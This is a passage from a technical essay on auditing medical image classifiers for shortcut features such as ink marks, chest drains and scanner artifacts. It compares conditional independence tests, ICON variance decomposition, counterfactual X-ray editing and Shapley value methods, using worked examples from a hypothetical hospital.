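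At the 1% level, we would expect about one false alarm in the 92 results of each column. The linear test gave one, but the decision-tree test gave four and the kernel test 12. Reimers and colleagues conclude that the models rarely or never use these features. I would trust the kernel test less than their conclusion implies, though the 23 predictions come from closely related models, so the test's errors on them may coincide. The image number may also be more relevant than it looks if images from the same clinic have neighbouring numbers.

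For the real features, the study found that melanoma predictions depended on asymmetry and border, and that seborrhoeic keratosis predictions depended on dermoscopic structures. It found no dependence on colour, although dermatologists consider colour relevant to melanoma. Among lesions with the same diagnosis, predictions also varied with the patient's age, the patient's skin colour and the coloured patches. A network can estimate age from image features such as body hair.

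The colour result may be due to how Reimers and colleagues measured colour. Their software assigned fixed ranges of colour values to six named colours, and recording noise can push a pixel out of its range. These errors could hide a real effect, as could random errors in the record of effusion.

The positive results could overstate how much the models depend on a feature, because features can be correlated even among patients with the same diagnosis, as heart size and effusion were among the heart failure patients. If large melanomas tend to be less symmetrical than small ones, a model that responded only to size would appear to depend on asymmetry. Age could cause the same error if the same disease looks different on older skin.

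### Ink marks and skin type

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* looks for shortcuts that nobody listed in advance, and can test 20,000 words as possible concepts. It examines models that take in images and text and produce text. The outcome is again the model's output, here the log probability of the word "malignant".

For each word, the method fits a regression that predicts the word's similarity scores from the model's internal activations. The coefficients define a direction v_k in the space of activations. The importance score is the average slope of the output along that direction,

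ψ_k = (1/N) Σ_i ⟨∇S(a_i), v_k⟩,

where a_i contains the activations for image i, and S is the output.

This score measures a slope inside the model, so it isn't marginal importance as defined here, which is an association across patients. It isn't conditional importance either, because the method fits each direction separately and doesn't hold other concepts fixed. If two concepts usually occur together, their directions may be nearly the same. *ICON decomposition* mentions a study of celebrity photographs in which "beard" and "necktie" had nearly the same direction, since both occur almost only in pictures of men. When the cosine of the angle between two directions is 0.9 and the output responds only to the first, the second still gets 90% of the first one's score.

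The study does condition on skin type, by running the whole analysis separately for patients with light and dark skin. The researchers tested OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, from a family of open models introduced in 2023, on each skin type with and without a few labelled examples in the prompt, which gave four conditions to compare. Adding the examples made the model more accurate for dark skin and less accurate for light skin.

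In all of these conditions except light skin with examples in the prompt, the concepts that most increased the probability of "malignant" included "tattoo" or "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin). The images that scored highest on these concepts actually showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. When the researchers added purple dots to artificial pictures of skin, the output changed in the same three conditions.

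A concept can be significant in one stratum and not in another without any real difference between the strata, so the ranking alone would have been weak evidence that skin type changes the model's dependence on ink. Other checks showed that a larger version of the model gave lower probabilities of malignancy when the background was a face or scalp.

### How ICON divides a layer's variance

A neural network processes an image in stages called layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. *ICON decomposition* estimates how much of the variance of those numbers each concept explains. The last layer's output is the prediction, so the method can describe both the prediction and the stages before it.

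Many auditors use a *linear probe*, a simple model trained to predict a concept from a layer's numbers. If it succeeds, the layer contains information about the concept, but the classifier's prediction may not depend on that information. The probe may also succeed only because the concept is correlated with something else in the layer. ICON is meant to avoid this by analysing all the concepts together, along with the true outcome.

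1. Give every concept, the outcome and every number in the layer a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
2. Find a weighted combination of the layer's numbers and a weighted combination of the concepts that vary together as much as possible. In symbols, choose u and v, each of length one, to maximise Cov(Hu, Cv), where H holds the layer's numbers and C the concepts and the outcome. This technique is called partial least squares.
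3. Remove what each combination explains from its own set of numbers, and repeat step 2 on the remainder. Stop when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
4. For each pair, rank the concepts by their squared weights in v. Add them to a regression in that order, and credit each one with the extra variance it explains.
5. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs, as a share of the layer's total variance.

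The shares and the unexplained remainder sum to one:

Σ_k Imp(c_k) + σ² = 1.

Step 4 determines which of two concepts gets the variance they share. We can see its effect by applying ICON to Version 2's flags, using only heart size and effusion as concepts and leaving out the diagnosis.

| Method | Heart size | Effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone | 50% | 24% |
| Each concept after the other | 28% | 2% |
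| ICON | 50% | 2% |

Heart size and effusion share 22% of the variance, and ICON gives all of it to heart size because heart size has the larger weight. The remaining 48% is unexplained. (ICON assumes linear relations, so effusion gets slightly less than the 2.5% it adds to the best possible model.)

The share is strictly conditional on all the other concepts only for the last concept in the order, although the paper describes every share this way. The first concept's share includes everything it would explain alone. The rule is a screening convention, as the paper acknowledges, and not a test of conditional independence. It has no p-value and no guaranteed limit on false alarms.

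The convention matters a lot when two concepts are near-duplicates. In the earlier classifier that gave equal weight to effusion and a blunted angle, ICON would assign about 98% of the variance to one and 2% to the other. Small chance differences in the sample would decide which one came first. Similarly, if the hospital's records were poor for the concept that drives the score but good for a correlated one, ICON could assign most of the variance to the correlated concept.

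### The simulation

The simulation mentioned earlier, in which irrelevant concepts were correlated with relevant ones, used small pictures of coloured shapes. Only 15 of its 100 concepts influenced the pictures. The researchers trained 90 networks and audited each with 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

The table gives the error of ICON and of the best alternative at each layer, on a scale from 0 (exact) to 1 (complete disagreement). Marginal R² is the share of variance that a concept explains on its own, and partial R² is a form of LOCO for linear models.

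| Layer | ICON | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the prediction | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| One before the prediction | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Prediction | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

ICON was clearly better inside the network, where a layer had between 128 and 8,192 numbers. For the prediction itself, which is a single number, ordinary partial R² did just as well. This evidence suggests that ICON adds little for an auditor who only wants to know about the prediction.

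In the layer before the prediction, ICON's error stayed near 0.20 as the number of audited concepts rose from 5 to 100, while the alternatives' errors reached 0.40 to 0.85. ICON's results stabilized with about 250 images, whereas partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it in that layer. Few hospitals have that many images with recorded concepts.

However, the simulation suited ICON's rule of giving shared variance to the stronger concept. The 15 influential concepts were independent of each other, and the correlated ones were irrelevant copies of them, so the rule was usually right. The simulation didn't include correlated findings that both influence the classifier, which can occur in a hospital.

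### A microscope lens that was never there

The next experiment used 24,536 photographs of skin lesions. The researchers trained ten networks, pasting a dark microscope lens into a different share of the melanoma images for each, from 0% to 90%, so that each could learn the lens as a shortcut to a different degree. They measured the shortcut's contribution as the accuracy each network lost when they removed the lens from its test images. This loss rose from 0.2 percentage points for the network trained with the lens in 10% of melanoma images to 7.0 points for the one trained with it in 90%.

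The analysis measured how much the nine artifacts and nine diagnoses on the audit list mattered to the model's prediction and to the layers before it. As the shortcut grew stronger, the lens's share of the list's total importance for the prediction rose from about 0% to 43%. For the clean network, the list left more than half of the prediction's variance unexplained, so these percentages describe only the explained part.

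The researchers then audited the clean network, which had never seen a lens in training, on sets of images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers at every correlation. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation and reached 12%, although the network had not changed. The researchers also tested a timestamp, which no network had trained on, and ICON again stayed below 1%. Of two methods based on concept directions, one gave the timestamp about 9% and the other gave it between 0.5% and 11%.

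ICON also showed that the networks differed in their last layers. The early layers of both the clean network and the one trained with a lens in 40% of melanomas contained information about the lens, as expected when it is visible in the image, but only the second network kept much of it in its last layers. A probe on an early layer could therefore have suggested that both networks relied on the lens.

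The researchers did not test ICON on a learned shortcut that was highly correlated with the diagnosis. They tracked the learned shortcut in images where lens and melanoma had a correlation of only 0.30. If the two nearly always occurred together and the network was accurate, ICON might put the diagnosis first in its order and attribute the lens's importance to it. We can't tell from the low score for an unlearned shortcut at a correlation of 0.94 whether ICON would detect a learned one there.

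### Drinking, age and brain scans

The researchers also audited two models of brain MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. In both audits, they used 30 concepts plus the outcome to investigate what explained the model's prediction. Nobody knew the correct explanation for either model.

One model identified binge drinkers with 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. According to ICON, sex explained more of the model's predictions than any other concept, and drinking explained almost nothing further. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it rated drinking and several health measures as important too, so it was unclear whether the model had detected a real sign of drinking.

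A simple calculation supports ICON. About half of the participants were men, about half were binge drinkers, and the correlation between sex and binge drinking was about 0.23. A model that only recognised men and called them binge drinkers would be right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the real model. When the researchers trained a new model on participants in whom sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy was only 53.3%.

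They describe this as close to chance, but a small signal may remain. With about 1,200 test participants, the standard error of the accuracy is about 1.4 points, so 53.3% is more than two standard errors above 50%. Their reported spread of 0.5 points comes from retraining the model and does not include this sampling error.

The other model predicted a person's age from the scan, with an average error of 2.9 years. Doctors hope to use the gap between predicted and real age as a sign of disease. This would fail if the predictions depended on scanner settings or social circumstances. ICON attributed about 77% of the prediction's variance to age and less than 1% to all the other concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained.

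The 77% adds little information, because age comes first in the order and gets credit for all the variance it explains alone, which is roughly what the model's accuracy (R² = 0.75) already implies. In any accurate model, the true outcome is likely to come first and get credit for the variance it shares with a shortcut. Sex could come first in the drinking model because that model was so inaccurate.

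For this model, the researchers therefore added a real conditional independence test, the GCM, to check whether the prediction depended on each of eight concepts given age and the other seven, in 3,738 participants. They also compared the model's errors in two groups, one in which a concept had its usual correlation with age and one in which it had almost none. If the model used the concept as a stand-in for age, its error should be higher in the second group.

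| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | Change in error, years | GCM p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 0.4% | 0.001 | not possible | <0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.1% | 0.082 | +0.010 | <0.001 |
| Frequency of drinking | 0.1% | 0.007 | −0.031 | <0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.1% | 0.000 | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.1% | 0.072 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.0% | 0.072 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
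| Sex | 0.0% | 0.108 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.360 | not possible | 0.15 |

Each concept's p-value is the largest from five versions of the model. Three concepts had p-values below the corrected threshold of 0.00625, and they were ICON's top three after age. The probe had ranked employment status first, but the GCM showed no significant dependence on it once age and the other concepts were held fixed.

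This agreement is encouraging, but ICON and the GCM are less independent than they look. They used many of the same participants, and both measure what is left after accounting for other concepts, so their results should agree on chance patterns as well as real ones. Blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold, and if it had passed, the match with ICON's top three would not have been exact.

The dependence on the scan date is also small. A GCM statistic of 89 with 3,738 participants corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.15 between the two sets of residuals. None of the changes in error was significant, but poor overlap prevented the error comparison for each method's top concept. For example, the youngest age groups included no retired people, so it was impossible to form a group in which employment was unrelated to age.

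### Testing a whole scan at once

These studies all examine named concepts, but Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images*, treat the entire image as one of the variables. They test the null hypothesis that a scan X is independent of a trait Y given background variables Z, such as age and sex. Y is a trait of the person, not a classifier's output or a label that a classifier should predict.

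The method first uses a neural network to turn each scan into a list of numbers. It then uses a conditional independence test to check whether those numbers are related to the trait, given the background variables. Several kinds of test can be used, including kernel, permutation and prediction-based tests.

The network must not learn its numbers from the trait values of the people in the test. Otherwise, it could learn patterns that match the trait in this sample only by chance, and these would look like dependence. A network trained on other data, or without using the trait, avoids this problem.

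Simnacher and colleagues applied the tests to brain scans and behavioural traits of healthy people in UK Biobank. Earlier studies of personality and brain structure had given ambiguous results, and their results supported the studies that found no relation. They also tested whether a set of background variables was enough to account for confounding, and found that a smaller set than the one currently used might work better.

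Replacing a scan with a list of numbers loses information but can't create a false relation, because if the whole scan is independent of a trait given the background variables, so is anything computed from the scan. A rejection therefore applies to the whole scan. A failure to reject is weaker evidence, because the network may have discarded the relevant detail.

Our hospital could use this kind of test to check whether the classifier's prediction still depends on the image once heart size and effusion are fixed. Without fixing any findings, the test would be pointless, since the classifier computes its prediction from the image. Rejecting conditional independence would mean that the two findings don't fully account for the classifier's behaviour. ICON's unexplained share gives similar information, but only for linear relations.

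### Does race add anything to the X-ray?

Kook and Lundborg instead conditioned on an image. They used data on 181,342 patients from MIMIC-CXR and asked whether race helps predict a pleural effusion when the X-ray, age and sex are known. The outcome is the label, meaning whether an effusion was recorded as visible, so the results describe the data and not any particular classifier. A pretrained network had turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, which they reduced to 111 while keeping 98% of the variance.

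They also ran the reverse test, which checks whether the X-ray adds information beyond race, age and sex. The table gives the approximate p-values.

| Question | GCM | PCM |
|---|---|---|
| Does race add to the X-ray, age and sex? | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸ |
| Does the X-ray add to race, age and sex? | 10⁻¹³⁸⁰⁶ | 10⁻¹²⁷⁰ |

For race, both tests reject their null hypotheses, but their p-values differ by a factor of more than 10⁷⁰.

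One possible reason is that opposite effects can cancel in the GCM, as they did for Version 3, while the PCM can still detect them. For example, among patients under 60, those of one race might be 3 percentage points more likely to have a recorded effusion than otherwise similar patients, while among patients over 60 they might be 3 percentage points less likely.

The data fit this explanation. Kook and Lundborg report that the correlations between the residuals of race and effusion were all below 0.015, and conclude that the linear signal is weak and the nonlinear signal stronger. Since race has only three categories here, the nonlinear signal probably means that the effect of race varies with age, sex or the image.

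For the X-ray, the order is reversed. Much of its relation to effusion is linear, so the GCM detects it directly. The PCM gains little from learning a more flexible relation and must set aside half the data to learn it.

The p-values are so small partly because there are so many patients. In a sample this large, a correlation of only 0.01 would give a p-value of about 0.00002. If the strength of the evidence simply grew with the sample, the PCM's 10⁻⁷⁸ would correspond to a p-value of about 0.02 with 2,400 patients, and the GCM's result would not be significant. In Kook and Lundborg's subsamples of 150, 600 and 2,400 patients, only the PCM rejected the null hypothesis.

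If the label recorded exactly what was visible in the X-ray, the full image would determine it, and race could add no information. The result must therefore come from some imperfection. The 111 numbers may leave out part of what the radiologist saw, and race may help to supply what is missing. An inaccurate record of heart size creates the same problem, which is why compressing a conditioning variable is riskier than compressing the variable under test. Errors in the labels could also differ by race, for example if radiologists at different sites write their reports differently.

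Errors in the regressions are another possible explanation. Both tests rely on random forests to remove the influence of the X-ray, and with 181,342 patients, small errors in those models can produce very small p-values. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right.

### Chest drains and pneumothorax

The best-known conditional comparison in chest imaging tests whether a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains. Among patients who have a pneumothorax, an auditor only has to compare how often the model detects it in those with and without a drain. This holds the true label fixed while comparing the model's predictions.

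Suppose a hospital has a pneumothorax classifier and 200 patients with the condition, of whom 160 already have a drain. The classifier flags 141 of those 160 (88%) and 27 of the 40 without a drain (68%). Its overall detection rate is 84%, mostly because it does well on patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated. The 40 untreated patients are the ones who would benefit from an alert, and the classifier misses almost a third of them.

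This gap is a problem for the hospital whatever its cause. It doesn't prove that the classifier responds to the drain, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, and a large one is easier to see. The same figures could come from a classifier that ignores drains:

| Pneumothorax | With a drain | Without a drain | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 140 | 20 | 95% |
| Small | 20 | 20 | 40% |

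Among pneumothoraces of the same size, the drain makes no difference here. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the larger share of large pneumothoraces in the treated group, so the auditor should hold size fixed as well as the label. Timing can have the opposite effect. A drain that has been working for a day may have removed most of the air and left a pneumothorax that is harder to see, so a classifier that did respond to drains might show a smaller gap, or none.

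A second comparison uses patients without a pneumothorax. Some of them have a drain for a pleural effusion, and a classifier that relies on drains should produce more false alarms for them than for patients without a drain. Pneumothorax size can't explain such a difference, because none of these patients has a pneumothorax. Effusion could explain it, so the auditor should compare drained patients with others who have an effusion but no drain. Excluding anyone who had a pneumothorax a few days earlier would also help, since a little unlabeled air may remain.

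The same comparison would clarify a result from *Visual concept ranking*. The researchers asked a multimodal model whether 400 chest X-rays from CheXpert were normal or abnormal, and "wiring" was among the most important of about 10,000 words. The images that scored highest for "wiring" showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. They call this an obvious shortcut, which is plausible, because such devices show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. But patients with wires also tend to have more visible disease, and the score didn't control for disease. An auditor could compare X-rays with and without wires among the 200 normal ones, if enough of them show wires.

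Small groups limit all these comparisons. With only 40 untreated patients, the 95% confidence interval for the hospital's 20-point gap runs from about 5 to 36 points. Splitting the patients by pneumothorax size leaves only 20 in each untreated group. The hospital would probably need to collect untreated cases for several years, or get them from other hospitals, before it could tell whether a classifier responds to drains or only to large pneumothoraces.

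## Does a conditional result show that the model uses the finding?

Suppose a valid test shows that effusion matters to the hospital's classifier among patients with enlarged hearts. This means only that scores and effusions vary together in that group, which doesn't establish that the classifier uses the fluid in the image. To find out whether the score would change without the fluid, someone usually has to change the fluid, or the numbers that represent it, and run the classifier again.

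### Statistical, functional and causal importance

Raskutti and colleagues separate several meanings of "important" by stating when a feature would be unimportant in each sense. They call each statement a null importance. Three of them are relevant to the radiologist's conclusion.

*Statistical importance* is what the tests so far have examined: whether the prediction varies with the finding within strata.

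*Functional importance* concerns the model as a formula. A feature x_j lacks it if some function g of the other features always gives the same output:

f(x) = g(x_{-j}) for all x.

"All x" includes combinations that no patient has. Weaker versions cover only the area near one input, or only the slope there, which many saliency maps measure. The slope can be misleadingly small. When Raskutti and colleagues computed saliency maps for handwritten zeros, the slopes almost vanished for the images that the network classified most confidently, because its output had levelled off.

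*Causal importance* concerns interventions. A finding lacks it if setting the finding to any value leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged:

P(Ŷ | do(Z_j = a)) = P(Ŷ | do(Z_j = b)) for all a and b.

Here "do" means that someone sets the value, as opposed to looking for patients who already have it.

A finding can be causally important without being conditionally important. In one of Raskutti and colleagues' examples, X determines M and M determines Y, so X adds no information about Y once M is known, although changing X would change Y. This could happen at our hospital if the classifier measured only the apparent width of the heart, and fluid next to the heart (effusion) made it look wider. Effusion would then make no difference to the score among images with the same apparent width, but adding effusion to an image would still raise the score by increasing that width.

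A conditional result can also appear when the model doesn't use the finding. Raskutti and colleagues simulated an outcome driven by unrecorded quantities, with six features that were noisy readings of those quantities. The outcome varied with each reading even when the other features were fixed, but changing a reading would not have changed the outcome. Similarly, when Version 2's 25-point gap came entirely from oedema, removing only the effusion from an image would not have changed the flag.

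Statistical and functional importance provably agree if the model's output is an exact function of the recorded features and changes smoothly enough with the feature being tested, and if that feature can still vary once the others are fixed. An image classifier's output is an exact function of the image, but seldom of a short list of findings. This theorem therefore gives an auditor little help in drawing conclusions about the model's formula from a conditional result.

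In one of their simulations, the formula used both features in several nearly identical pairs, but the lasso, a regression that drops unneeded features, gave one feature in each pair a weight of zero.

### When two findings always occur together

Suppose radiographers use a bedside machine for every patient with an effusion and for nobody else, and the machine prints "PORTABLE" in the corner of the image. One classifier might respond only to the effusion, another only to the word, a third only when both are present, and a fourth when at least one is present. All four would flag the same patients, so no analysis of the hospital's archive could tell them apart, however large the archive.

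Editing one image that shows both would separate them:

| Image | Fluid only | Word only | Needs both | Needs either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Word erased | Flag | No flag | No flag | Flag |
| Fluid removed | No flag | Flag | No flag | Flag |
| Both removed | No flag | No flag | No flag | No flag |

The last column shows that redundancy can also hide a classifier's response from an intervention. Neither edit alone changes the output, so an auditor who made only single edits might conclude that the classifier responds to neither finding. The auditor would have to remove both findings to see that it responds to at least one.

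Erasing a word takes a few seconds, but removing an effusion is much harder because something has to replace the fluid, and nobody knows exactly what the lung and diaphragm behind it looked like.

### Shuffling concepts in captions

Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024), in *DEPICT*, address that problem with a diffusion model that generates images from text. They write a caption listing the concepts in each image, shuffle one concept across the captions, and generate a new set of images. They then measure how much worse the classifier does on these than on images generated from the original captions.

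Shuffling assigns the concept at random, as a clinical trial assigns a treatment. Raskutti and colleagues prove that marginal and causal importance are the same under random assignment, so an auditor wouldn't need to hold other concepts fixed. This works only if the generator changes nothing except the shuffled concept.

Jabbour and colleagues first used classifiers that compute their output as a weighted sum of concept scores, so they knew each concept's true importance. The table shows how closely each method's importance values correlated with the true ones. LIME, like Grad-CAM, marks influential regions of an image.

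| Classifiers | DEPICT | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classifiers of coloured shapes | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 15 scene classifiers, each trained to depend on one object | 0.73 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| 6 ordinary scene classifiers | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

DEPICT did worst on the ordinary classifiers, which are the most like those an auditor would meet. Its 95% confidence interval for them was −0.05 to 0.66. Three of the six also performed too differently on generated and real photographs to meet DEPICT's own requirements.

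They then trained three pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They selected the training images so that pneumonia always went with obesity for one classifier, age over 60 for another and one particular sex for the third. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

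| Trait | Real images | Generated images | Generated, trait shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Age over 60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Sex | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The small differences between the first two columns suggest that the generated X-rays were good enough for these classifiers. Jabbour and colleagues used a separate network that recognises concepts to check whether shuffling one trait had changed anything else. Its performance also changed for lung opacity and lung lesions. Opacity is a sign of pneumonia, so a change in it could account for part of the drops, and they therefore advise caution. The captions also included the radiologist's report, which might mention the patient's original age and so weaken the edit.

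These classifiers were extreme cases, so the drops show that DEPICT can detect a strong dependence. They give little information about how often it would report a dependence that doesn't exist. Like the other measures based on prediction error, DEPICT can miss a dependence that doesn't affect accuracy.

### Changing a finding inside the network

Another option is to change the classifier's internal numbers. Singla, Wallace and colleagues did this to a DenseNet-121 trained on MIMIC-CXR in *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation* (2021). They used *mediation analysis*, which measures how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate step.

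1. Find the internal numbers, or units, that best predict a concept such as a blunted costophrenic angle, using a regression that selects only a few.
2. Use a generator to alter an X-ray until the classifier's decision flips.
3. Run the original X-ray through the network again, but give the concept's units the values they had for the altered one.

The *indirect effect* is the average proportional change in the score at step 3. The *direct effect* is measured with the reverse swap, where the concept's units keep their original values and all other units take the new ones.

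The complete alteration changed the score by an average of 97% for an enlarged heart, 89% for effusion and 96% for oedema, so the generator usually flipped the decision. The concepts with the largest indirect effects were ones that clinicians associate with each diagnosis, and randomly chosen units had little effect. TCAV, an earlier method that measures the slope of the output along a concept's direction, gave the same top ten concepts in a different order.

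Step 1 is the weak point because one unit can be relevant to several concepts, as Singla and colleagues found. If the units for effusion also respond to heart size, swapping them changes both, and the indirect effect can't show which one mattered. Comparing the chosen units with random ones doesn't test for this, since it shows only that the chosen units matter more than arbitrary ones. Step 2 has a related problem. Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* that many different alterations can produce the desired change in a prediction. The generator may therefore alter irrelevant features.

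*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) applies mediation analysis during training. The training objective rewards a network when active concepts cause its output, and pushes the internal representations of absent concepts towards zero. This could make the units easier to separate, but the method produces a new model, so it can't audit one that a hospital already uses.

Son, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *An interpretable and interactive deep learning algorithm*, also designed their network to make the intervention possible. It looks for 15 findings in photographs of the retina, then diagnoses eight diseases from the features it used to recognise them. They trained and tested it on 103,262 images. Their *counterfactual attribution ratio* compares the odds of a disease when a finding is almost certainly present with the odds when it is almost certainly absent, leaving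 the rest of the representation as it was:

CAR = exp[(logit(1 − ε) − logit(ε)) × ⟨v, w⟩].

Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), and ε is a small probability that stands for "almost certainly absent". The unit vector w is the direction in which the finding's score rises, and v contains the disease's weights on that finding's features. If ε is 0.005 and ⟨v, w⟩ is 0.2, the finding multiplies the odds of the disease by about 8.

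A finding can be associated with a diagnosis without the network using it to make that diagnosis. Epiretinal membrane, a layer of scar tissue on the retina, often occurs with a macular hole, a gap at the retina's centre. The two were strongly associated in the records of the 57 ophthalmologists who labelled the images. But the network's diagnosis of epiretinal membrane depended on the finding "membrane" and not on the hole.

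The ratio describes the formula, so it needs no comparison between patients. It is the same for every patient because the network adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of each disease. A classifier like Version 2, in which effusion matters only when the heart is enlarged, doesn't add features this way and would need more than one ratio.

A ratio near 1 doesn't quite show that the finding is irrelevant, either. Son and colleagues found that the features for haemorrhage also distinguished patterns of bleeding typical of different diseases. Changing the haemorrhage score doesn't change that pattern, so the ratio wouldn't measure how much a diagnosis depended on the pattern. Son and colleagues mainly checked their ratios against the ophthalmologists' associations. This comparison can show whether the network's reasoning looks medically sensible, but not whether each change affected only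 one finding.

The method was also tried on chest X-rays, with five findings and three diseases. The diagnosis of oedema depended on effusion and on interstitial opacity, a hazy or net-like pattern in the lungs.

### Editing the X-ray itself

Diffusion models and the related flow models have largely replaced the type of generator that Singla and colleagues used, and have made direct editing of X-rays more practical. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used text prompts to add one finding at a time to existing X-rays with normal reports, then ran four existing classifiers on the edited images. Adding one finding changed the predictions for all the others. In one classifier, for example, an added lung mass raised the scores for every other finding. The researchers regard this as evidence of shortcuts.

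To check the edits, a radiologist and a radiology resident each examined 400 edited X-rays without knowing the prompts. They considered 93% of the images realistic and found an effusion in 93% of the images meant to show one. They also saw an unrequested enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other prompts.

An edit that also changes other findings can make a model seem to use a finding it ignores. Suppose the hospital adds an effusion to 1,000 X-rays with normal hearts, and the generator also enlarges 40% of the hearts. Version 1, which responds only to heart size, would flag 10% of the originals and 38% of the edited images, so effusion would seem to raise the rate by 28 points. If a radiologist discarded the images in which the heart had grown, and the hospital compared the rest with their own originals, the gap would disappear. So when an edit changes more than it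 should, the auditor still has to hold the other findings fixed.

The figure of 35% to 50% may be too high. The reading study included no unedited X-rays, so we don't know how often these two readers would have called the heart enlarged in an unedited X-ray. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may have made their realism figures too optimistic, and that edits could contain changes too subtle for a person to see.

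When researchers asked for oedema, the heart was enlarged in 92% of the images. They consider this reasonable because oedema usually comes from a failing heart. It is reasonable for showing how a patient would look after developing heart failure, but not for testing whether a classifier responds to oedema itself. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* deals with this ambiguity by requiring a causal model of the concepts, which determines what else changes when one of them does. Its first test used photographs of celebrities. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) belongs to a line of work that builds such relations into the classifier.

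*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a causal model. Its method, RadCF, infers the random noise that would have produced a patient's X-ray, given the recorded view, sex, age and effusion status. It then changes one of these attributes and regenerates the image from the same noise, which should preserve everything else about the patient. On one dataset, it can also add or remove a medical device.

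Researchers check whether an edit that changes nothing returns the original image, whether a second edit can undo the first, and whether the results look realistic. They also use separate classifiers to check that the intended attribute changed and the others didn't. After RadCF changed the view, meaning the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest, these classifiers found the intended view in 99.6% of images and the original sex in 94.8%, but the original effusion status in only 72.6%.

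Much of this shortfall may come from errors in the effusion classifier or its labels, since the three other generators in the comparison scored between 71% and 76%. The classifier's accuracy on unedited images would be the natural comparison. If the shortfall came from the edits instead, that would rule out using them to test whether an effusion classifier depends on the view. Xing and colleagues report that their edited images can reveal and reduce shortcuts in another classifier.

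No check can establish that an edited X-ray shows what the patient would have looked like, because, as *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* notes, nobody can produce a patient with the altered anatomy. Cooke and colleagues used the nearest substitute, real follow-up X-rays of patients who had developed the finding within two years. The edited images were closer to the originals than the follow-ups were by one measure of similarity, but usually further away by two others.

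Training a classifier on edited images can also introduce a new bias. Cooke and colleagues trained a classifier on real and edited X-rays, which improved its accuracy for most findings and largely removed the shortcuts. But each edit had added only one finding, and the new classifier tended to underestimate other findings when one was already present.

An auditor can select real images instead of generating them. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses test sets in which all four combinations of chest drain and pneumothorax, present or absent, are equally common. This removes the correlation between the drain and the diagnosis, but patients with drains may still differ from the others in unrecorded ways.

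### What should replace a finding that is left out?

The same disagreement about interventions and associations divides researchers who use Shapley values. To calculate one, software fills in values for the features that aren't held fixed. For *marginal* Shapley values, it draws these from the whole population, regardless of the fixed features. For *conditional* Shapley values, which SHAP-XRT relates to hypothesis tests, it draws only values that are plausible given the fixed features.

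The choice matters even for Version 1. Treat its flag rate as a score that depends only on recorded heart size, and take a patient with both findings. The score is 80%, compared with an average of 38%, and the two methods divide the 42-point difference as follows:

| Method | Enlarged heart | Effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 42 points | 0 points |
| Conditional | 28 points | 14 points |

With conditional values, knowing about the effusion raises the expected score from 38% to 66%, because most patients with an effusion have an enlarged heart. Once heart size is known, effusion adds nothing, so its conditional value is the average of 28 and 0, which is 14 points. With marginal values, the missing heart size comes from the whole population whether or not there is an effusion, so the expected score stays at 38%.

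Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the marginal method in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They argue that leaving a feature out should count as an intervention on the model's inputs, and that using conditional values confuses this intervention with observing a patient. The theoretical justification for SHAP, a popular software package, used conditional averages, but the software approximated them with marginal ones. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right, and that attempts to "improve" it by making it more conditional are mistaken.

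*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports that Aas and colleagues take the other side, arguing that marginal values can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. The model that adds the difference between two always-equal features is an example. If each feature is 1 in half of the cases and 0 in the rest, a case in which both are 1 has marginal Shapley values of +0.5 and −0.5, while both conditional values are zero. The difference is zero in every real case, so the marginal values come entirely from combinations that never occur.

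Janzing and colleagues think an explanation should describe how the model responds to its inputs. An auditor needs to know this before using Version 1 at a hospital where effusions and enlarged hearts seldom occur together. The conditional method instead describes the information a feature gives about the prediction in the population being studied. That may be more useful to someone who has only part of a patient's record and wants to predict the score.

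*Causal Shapley Values* proposes a third method, which intervenes on the features in the world instead of on the model's inputs. It also separates direct from indirect effects. In the example where fluid made the heart look wider, effusion would affect the score only indirectly, through the apparent width.

All three methods still average over different sets of known features, so none of them alone is enough to answer the radiologist's question. Raskutti and colleagues also warn that positive and negative contributions can cancel out, so a value of zero doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant.
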